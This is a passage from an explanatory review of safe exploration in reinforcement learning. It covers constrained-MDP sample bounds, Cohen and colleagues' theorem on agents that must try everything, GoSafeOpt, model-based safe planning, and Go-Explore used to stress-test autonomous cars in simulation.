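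All of these algorithms keep separate estimates for every state. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) instead assumes that a compact description captures how the environment behaves. Its regret bound depends on the size of that description rather than on the number of states, but grows as K^(3/4). For a million episodes, K^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √K, again ignoring the other factors.

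### Preparing for one task or for all of them

For a comparison of goal focus with broad coverage, the more useful measure is how many episodes an agent needs before it can produce a good policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer this for a single task with one cost limit. If the final policy may fall short of the best reward by ε and exceed the cost limit by ε, their algorithm needs about

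SAH³/ε²

episodes. This matches the lower bound for learning a task with no constraint at all. A small tolerance thus makes the cost limit almost free, as far as the number of episodes is concerned.

Finding a final policy with no violation takes about SAH⁵/(ε²G²) episodes, which is H²/G² times as many as when some violation is allowed. With H = 20 steps per episode and a largest slack of G = 2, that is a hundred times as many. The increase comes from a safety margin, m. The agent has to aim for d − m, slightly below the real limit d, to allow for errors in its estimates.

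It could meet the stricter limit by following the best allowed policy most of the time and the most cautious policy in a fraction m/G of episodes. The most cautious policy costs G less than the limit, so this lowers the average cost by at least m. The reward lost is at most H in each of those episodes, or mH/G on average. To keep this loss below ε/2, the agent can choose

m = εG/(2H)

With ε = 1, H = 20 and G = 2, the margin is 0.05, so the agent must estimate costs to within 0.05 instead of 1. Replacing ε with m in SAH³/ε² gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²G²), which is the stricter bound apart from the factor of 4. Liu and colleagues show that this bound also matches a known lower bound.

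The zero-violation guarantee covers only the final policy, which picks at random from all the policies the agent used while learning. Some of those policies may exceed the limit, as long as their average doesn't. During learning, the paper bounds only the signed violation.

In reward-free exploration, the agent gathers data before anyone tells it the task. It must then be able to plan for whatever reward it receives, without further exploration. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this to constrained problems and gives a bound of about

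min(q, S) × SAH⁴/ε²

where q is the number of separate signals that make up the possible tasks. If every later task is some trade-off between two signals, such as speed and battery use, then q = 2 and the agent needs about 2H times as many episodes as Liu and colleagues' tolerant version. If the task could be anything, the ratio rises to S × H. Part of the difference probably comes from the analysis, since the paper's bound for constrained tasks has one more factor of H than the best earlier result.

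The factor of S arises because the agent must estimate more to plan for any task than to plan for one. For one task, it must estimate an action's average future reward, and the error in that average shrinks as 1/√n after n tries. For any task, it must estimate the probability of every possible next state, and the combined error in these S probabilities shrinks only as √(S/n). With 100 states and 10,000 tries, the two errors are about 0.01 and 0.1. Reducing the second to 0.01 would take a million tries.

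An agent that knows its task therefore needs much less precision. But both bounds still contain S × A, so neither guarantees that the agent can leave part of the environment unvisited. SageMPC's bound, which is the same with or without a goal, has a similar limitation. The S × H ratio also compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that preparing for every task must require that much more exploration.

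Reward-free exploration can have safety limits too. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) studies an agent that receives noisy measurements of cost but no reward. The agent has to keep the sum of its violations at each step small, then produce a nearly optimal safe policy for any reward. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) argues, as its title indicates, that safety adds very little to the number of samples. If so, most of the samples are needed to prepare for any reward rather than to stay safe.

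### An agent that has to try everything

All of these bounds assume that a new episode begins after every failure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent runs continuously, without resets, and has to allow for every environment that a computer program could describe.

They consider asymptotically optimal agents. In every such environment, the agent's expected future reward must approach the best still possible from its current position. This requirement is modest in one respect, because an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can meet it by earning as much reward as is possible there. A weaker version requires the agent to do this well only on average over time.

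The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no course of action in the agent's real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

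The proof starts by showing that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose an agent presses a red button three times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment is identical, except that a fourth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both, so it never makes the fourth press in the second environment either. There, it keeps choosing clearly less reward than it could get, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to press the button infinitely often.

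The same argument applies to any finite course of action that a program could describe. If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. With unlimited attempts, it falls to zero.

"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word for some of the cases the theorem covers. A robot fenced off from every hazard can't destroy itself, but it may still do its job well. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program, and reserve it for capable agents in the real world, where being unable to reach any dangerous state would mean a severe loss of ability.

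An algorithm can also avoid the theorem's limit by guaranteeing less. DOPE guarantees low regret only in environments that restart after each episode and have fixed rules, so it doesn't have to allow for a button whose effect changes on the fourth press. Its safe baseline and pessimistic cost estimates let it reject a policy without trying it. SageMPC has a narrower aim because it measures performance only against places the vehicle can reach safely, so missing a reward on the far side of a pit doesn't count against it.

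An agent that weighs the likely benefit of exploring against the loss may stop exploring. In an example based on one in the paper, lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B has a 50% chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 on every pull after that. A reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. At the start, trying lever B once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If lever B still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. One more try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent settles for lever A. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal because it may miss higher rewards later, but it no longer has to test everything.

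Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more the agent expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. They prove that the probability of a handover falls to zero and that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs include the mentor's true policy as a possibility, and that the agent gives little weight to the distant future.

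They tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that would take 30 points per step from the agent forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. But its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

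## When is broad coverage worth its cost?

Mentee did well on its grid because its mentor already knew where the traps were. An agent without that help has to decide how widely to explore, and if it explores only where its task seems to lead, it can miss the best solution. The case for broad coverage is strongest when the reward leads the agent the wrong way, when the best solution lies in a safe region cut off from the known safe region, when nobody has set the task yet, or when the crashes happen only in simulation.

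### A penalty that teaches a robot to stand still

Ecoffet and colleagues' disaster robot may stop looking for survivors if it is penalized for damage to itself. Suppose that searching a room has a 1% chance of finding a survivor, worth 100 points, and a 20% chance of damaging the robot. Without a penalty for damage, searching earns 1 point on average and standing still earns nothing, so the robot should search. With a penalty of 10 points, searching loses 1 point on average, and the robot learns to stand still. Practice might have cut the chance of damage to 5%, and searching would then earn half a point on average even with the penalty, but the robot gets no practice if it stands still.

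The same thing happened in Pitfall, where standard agents learned to stand still. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to frequent penalties and a lack of rewards. Go-Explore gets past the penalties because, by default, it doesn't use the score to choose which cell to explore from. In the 2019 runs with hand-chosen features, the search stopped finding new rooms and cells after about 2 billion frames, but its score kept rising for another billion as it replaced routes with better ones.

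Although full coverage got Go-Explore out of the first trap, the search stopped at about 70,000 points on average, out of a possible 112,000. It had visited every room but could not find a better route by exploring from those in its archive. The archive keeps only one route per cell, so the search may have discarded a lower-scoring route that would have led to more points later.

An engineer could instead reward the agent for making progress, but a reward that describes the goal in more detail can make the agent less safe. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns points for getting closer to a coffee machine. It may knock over furniture or drive through a wall to get there.

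The usual reply is to take damage out of the reward and count it as a separate cost. In the disaster example, with one room per episode, a cost limit of 0.2 per episode lets the robot search every time. A limit of 0.1 lets it search in half of its episodes, for an average of 0.5 points. If damage were instead penalized in the reward, any penalty above 5 points would stop the search completely. A separate cost would also have dealt with the coffee robot if its designers had counted broken furniture as a cost.

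A limit can still act like a penalty in two cases. The first is a limit of zero, which rules out every search unless the robot can tell beforehand which rooms are safe. The second can occur because many algorithms enforce the limit by training the robot on reward minus λ times cost. Until the robot finds its first survivor, no search in its data has earned a reward, so any λ above zero makes standing still look better than searching. Standing still then lowers λ, but even at zero the two options only look equally good. The robot needs another reason to search, such as a novelty bonus larger than the average penalty. With λ = 5 and a 20% chance of damage, the average penalty is 1 point per search.

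In *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022) observed similar behaviour in Safety Gym. A version of PPO with a multiplier on cost kept to its limit more reliably than the other constrained methods they tested, but usually earned very little reward. The robots often stood still or drove in circles for whole rounds of training to avoid collisions. Two methods that enforce the limit in other ways earned more reward but broke the limit. The researchers set the limit at the cost their own algorithm had reached by the end of its training, and a looser limit might have got the robots moving.

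Separating cost from reward also doesn't solve the problem of sparse reward. If Pitfall's penalties were counted as a cost, an agent would no longer have a reason to stand still, but it would still have to find the game's few rewards.

### Safe settings on the far side of a gap

SafeOpt and similar algorithms expand a safe set outward from a starting point known to be safe. Suppose a robot arm's controller is safe with a gain from 1 to 3 or from 5 to 7, but unstable in between. If SafeOpt starts at 2, it can never certify 4 as safe, so it never tries 6, even if 6 is the best gain.

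*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that can cross such a gap. It tries a setting it can't certify as safe, watches the machine closely, and switches to a safe setting before anything goes wrong.

The program first explores locally, much as SafeOpt does, and collects backups while exploring. The machine's next move depends only on its present state and its controller, so a setting that was safe for a whole run is also safe when started from any state in that run. The program stores each of those states with the setting, so every safe run provides many backups without further experiments. An earlier algorithm, GoSafe, had to explore the states deliberately, which made it impractical for machines with more than about three state variables.

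Once local exploration has nothing left to find, the program picks the setting outside the safe set whose safety is most uncertain, and runs it. At each measurement, the run continues only if some stored backup satisfies

l ≥ L × (D + m)

where l is a lower bound on the backup's safety margin over its whole run, D is the distance from the machine's present state to the stored state, m is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement, and L is the Lipschitz constant, as in SafeMDP's safety test.

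Suppose that l = 0.5, L = 1 and m = 0.1. When the machine is 0.38 away from the stored state, the right-hand side is 0.48, which is less than l, so the run continues. At the next measurement the distance is 0.45 and the right-hand side is 0.55, which is more than l, so the backup takes over. This is still in time, because the backup's margin from the present state is at least 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05.

If the run ends without needing a backup, the program adds the setting to the safe set and explores locally around it. If a backup took over, the program adds the setting to a list of failures and retries it only if backups collected later would have let the run continue past the point where it stopped. The search ends when every setting is either in the safe set or on the list of failures.

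The program does run settings that might be unsafe, so its protection depends on the backup arriving in time. Sukhija and colleagues prove that all experiments stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The proof requires a safe setting to start from, a known L for both settings and states, and a known m. If the true m is larger than the user thinks, the backup can come too late. The method also can't handle a budget for total cost, because the run before the switch and the backup after it could each stay within their own budgets but together exceed the limit.

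In a simulated test, each program tuned two numbers in the controller of a robot arm that had to reach a target position. A grid search, which would have been too dangerous on a real arm, revealed a separate safe region. In 20 runs of 200 experiments each, SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting setting, while GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the grid search's best result. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's experiments were safe, against 100% for SafeOpt, so roughly four of its 4,000 experiments were unsafe. These failures happened during local exploration, not during the jumps, and Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

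In a second simulated task, following a path, both methods were safe throughout, and GoSafeOpt again found much better settings than the other method. A third method, which discourages unsafe experiments but allows them, performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe experiments. The backups therefore didn't reduce GoSafeOpt's performance much in this task.

The researchers then used a real robot arm that had to follow a path beside a wall. All three runs, of 50 experiments each, were safe, and GoSafeOpt found a better setting than a version of SafeOpt did. With this setting, the arm was stiffer along the path and followed it more accurately than with the manufacturer's setting. Three runs are too few to say much about rare failures, and the researchers used a simulator to choose some of the values that the method's safety depends on.

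GoSafeOpt covers the space of settings broadly. It chooses which uncertified setting to try next regardless of how well that setting is likely to perform, so some experiments test settings that could never be the best. This is reasonable when an experiment takes a minute and the local search can't find any further improvement.

This method cannot cross a physical gap, however. Every state in a run has to be close to a state with a known backup, so the machine can jump between settings but not between places. A warehouse robot still couldn't use the method to reach a safe storeroom through a forbidden aisle. Neither broad nor goal-directed exploration can cross that kind of gap without outside information or risking a crash.

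### Tasks that nobody has set yet

A robot that knows its task can ignore most of a building, but its next task may lie in a part it ignored. On the invented map of 400 cells, each task needs a corridor of 40 cells. If the robot discards its data after each task, it will have mapped 400 cells after ten tasks, as many as if it had mapped the whole building at the start. If it has more than ten tasks, it maps fewer cells in total by covering the whole building first.

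The argument is considerably weaker if the robot keeps its data between tasks, as it should. If each task needs a random tenth of the cells, the robot will on average have mapped about 164 cells after 5 tasks, 260 after 10 and 351 after 20. Because the total can never exceed 400, exploring one task at a time takes no more measurements than mapping everything first, and it takes fewer if the tasks stop early or keep using the same corridors.

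The better argument for mapping first is that exploring may be easier before the robot starts work. It may have a week of supervised testing, with staff on hand to retrieve it, and no help afterwards. If mapping a cell takes ten times as much effort during work as during testing, mapping 40 cells for a single task takes as much effort as mapping the whole area during testing. A rover that may need an escape route at short notice also has to explore in advance. And for some tasks, goal-focused search saves little exploration. SageMPC's car, for example, explored almost the whole area to get around one large obstacle.

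A map also goes out of date. If someone rearranges the shelves every month, most of the cells the robot mapped in advance will have changed before it needs them.

A robot can reuse other products of exploration besides a map. Yang and Spaan found that a policy that had explored widely within a cost limit helped a second agent learn a later task sooner and stay safe. A learned model of how a machine moves should also help with later tasks, since it doesn't depend on the task. In *Guided Safe Shooting*, Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work showing that more exploratory data give better models, and they search for varied plans partly to collect such data.

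The agent learns a model that predicts the next state. Before each action, it uses the model to simulate 100 plans, each 10 steps long. It then takes the first action of the plan with the lowest predicted cost, using predicted reward to break ties. Because the search happens inside the model, a bad plan does no damage unless the model wrongly predicts that it is safe.

The simplest version generates the plans at random. Another uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that also inspired Go-Explore's archive. It sorts plans into a 50-by-50 grid by the behaviour they produce, keeps the safest plan in each cell, and makes new plans by varying those with no predicted safety cost. Paolo and colleagues also ran both planners without any safety rule, which separates the effect of variety from that of the rule.

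The experiments used two simulated machines. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part pendulum and gets more reward the higher its tip goes, but raising the tip above a certain height is unsafe. In Pendulum, the agent must swing a single pendulum upright without passing through a forbidden range of angles. The table shows the average reward per step late in training and the share of steps that were unsafe. Rewards in Pendulum are negative, so a figure closer to zero is better.

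| Planner | Acrobot reward | Acrobot unsafe steps | Pendulum reward | Pendulum unsafe steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, with safety rule | 1.35 | 1.1% | −2.09 | 0.35% |
| Varied, with safety rule | 1.64 | 1.1% | −2.20 | 0.63% |
| Random, no safety rule | 2.07 | 24.8% | −2.70 | 1.49% |
| Varied, no safety rule | 2.12 | 25.6% | −2.53 | 3.01% |

The safety rule provided nearly all of the safety. In Acrobot, the varied planner earned more reward than the random one at the same level of safety, so an engineer could in principle give up some of that reward for extra caution. In Pendulum, the random planner was slightly better on both reward and safety. Early in training, the varied planner was safer than the random one in Pendulum (0.54% of steps unsafe, against 1.23%) but less safe in Acrobot (2.45% against 1.85%), and the margins of error were wide. Without the safety rule, variety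 if anything made Pendulum less safe.

The Pendulum results also complicate the argument about deception, because both planners earned more reward with the safety rule than without it. Paolo and colleagues think the forbidden range cut off the half of the search space with lower rewards, and so pushed the agent towards the better way of swinging up. A safety constraint that can discourage useful exploration can also happen to steer the agent towards a better solution.

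Each machine had only one task, so the experiments don't test whether the model would have been useful for a second task. The planner takes the reward function as given and applies it to the model's predictions, so an engineer could replace the reward function without retraining the model. The model's accuracy in the states that a new task requires would depend on how widely the agent had explored.

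### Looking for crashes on purpose

In a simulator, an engineer may want the agent to crash. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest searching for diverse catastrophes, either alongside the search for reward or instead of it. In that search, effort spent on unsafe regions isn't wasted.

Testing of autonomous cars already works partly this way. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with a deep reinforcement learning agent and with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that concentrates on the branches that have looked most promising. Each program controlled a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It lost a little reward for each unlikely action and much more if the run ended without a collision.

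This reward is deceptive when the car drives well. The program received a hint about the distance between the car and the pedestrian only in the easy scenario. The hard scenario covered the same length of time as the medium one but used twice as many steps.

| Scenario | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy: hint, 50 steps | Found the most likely failures | Found failures | Found failures, with the worst result |
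| Medium: no hint, 50 steps | Found none | Found more likely failures than Go-Explore | Found failures |
| Hard: no hint, 100 steps | Found none | Found none | Found failures |

Go-Explore was the worst method when the reward guided the search towards a failure, but the only one that worked when the reward gave no guidance and the run was long. A second phase, modelled on Go-Explore's robustification, made the failures more likely in every case. Even after this phase, Go-Explore's failures in the easy scenario were less likely than those deep reinforcement learning had found without it.

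The experiment is weaker evidence about covering an environment's states than it seems. Koren and Kochenderfer treated the simulator as a black box, so they defined each cell by the step number and the latest action, not by the positions of the car and the pedestrian. Two runs can therefore fall into the same cell even when the pedestrian is in quite different places. The program kept a varied set of actions for each step but did not record which traffic situations it had covered. All three scenarios also took place at the same pedestrian crossing.

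A search for crashes in a simulator can find crashes that exist only in the simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) addresses part of this problem by searching a crude simulator first and then checking the results in a detailed one. The first search used deep reinforcement learning instead of Go-Explore, but the check works like robustification, with a crash from the crude simulator as the demonstration. If the program moves its starting point back five times in a row without causing a crash in the detailed simulator, it rejects the original crash as a product of the crude simulator.

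The table shows three of their case studies, each with a different shortcut in the crude simulator. The last column applies when the program also carries over the policy it learned in that simulator.

| Shortcut in the crude simulator | Crude steps | Detailed steps without the crude search | Detailed steps with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 15,230 |
| Rounded numbers | 57,200 | 46,800 | 2,840 |
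| No filtering of sensor noise | 112,000 | 44,800 | 2,750 |

In the last case, the method replaced about 42,000 detailed steps with 112,000 crude ones, so it saves time only if a crude step takes less than about 38% as long as a detailed one. Koren and colleagues expect detailed simulators to be far slower than crude ones, because they run the car's full software and model its sensors. But even a crash that also occurs in the detailed simulator could be impossible on a real road.

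*GOOSE* (2024), which is unrelated to Turchetta and colleagues' GoOSE algorithm, also does this kind of search, using goal-conditioned reinforcement learning to generate safety-critical scenarios. If an engineer can describe a crash in advance, searching for it directly may well be quicker than covering many scenarios, as in the easy scenario at the crossing. Broad coverage is more useful for finding failures that nobody has thought to describe.

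### Learning from unsafe states

Marchesini and colleagues provide better evidence that visits to unsafe states can make an agent safer. Their method, Safety-Oriented Search, trains an agent with ordinary PPO, which does not account for cost, and stores the unsafe states the agent enters. It periodically makes several slightly altered copies of the agent's neural network and tests whether any is safer.

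The method uses the stored unsafe states to decide how much to alter each of the network's weights. It draws random noise for each weight and divides it by the weight's sensitivity, which is how strongly the weight affects the agent's actions in those states. With noise of 0.1, a weight with a sensitivity of 2 changes by 0.05 and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 changes by 0.2. Either change shifts the actions in those states by about 0.1. The altered copies of the network therefore try somewhat different actions near danger without losing the skills the agent has already learned.

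The program then runs every copy in the simulator and keeps those that earn at least as much reward as the original at no higher cost. Of these, it picks the one that least often breaks a few hand-written rules, such as turning or backing away when a hazard is close ahead. If no copy is better, training continues with the original.

In six Safety Gym tasks, with ten runs per task, the agent earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO. By the end of training, its safety cost was close to that of the PPO agent with a multiplier, which often stood still. The search added only about 4% to the training time because the copies ran in parallel.

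Two further tests show that the unsafe states mattered. When Marchesini and colleagues altered the copies with plain random noise, or calculated the sensitivities from arbitrary states instead of unsafe ones, the agent earned less reward than ordinary PPO and had a higher cost. Leaving out the hand-written rules hurt performance less, and the agent still did better than the constrained methods.

The method can't keep an agent safe during training, because it has nothing to learn from until the agent has entered some unsafe states. It also needs a simulator to test the copies in. It therefore uses simulated accidents to make the final policy safer, much as Ecoffet and colleagues propose.

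However, its unsafe states came from an agent pursuing a task, not from a search for every kind of danger, so they were mistakes the agent was actually likely to make. A Go-Explore search for catastrophes would collect a wider range, including dangers the agent might meet only after its surroundings changed. It would probably also collect many crashes that no policy could have prevented, as Corso and colleagues found in their stress tests. An agent can't learn a safer action from a state where every action ends in a crash, but it could still learn to stay away from that state if the collection also includes earlier states where a different action would have avoided it.
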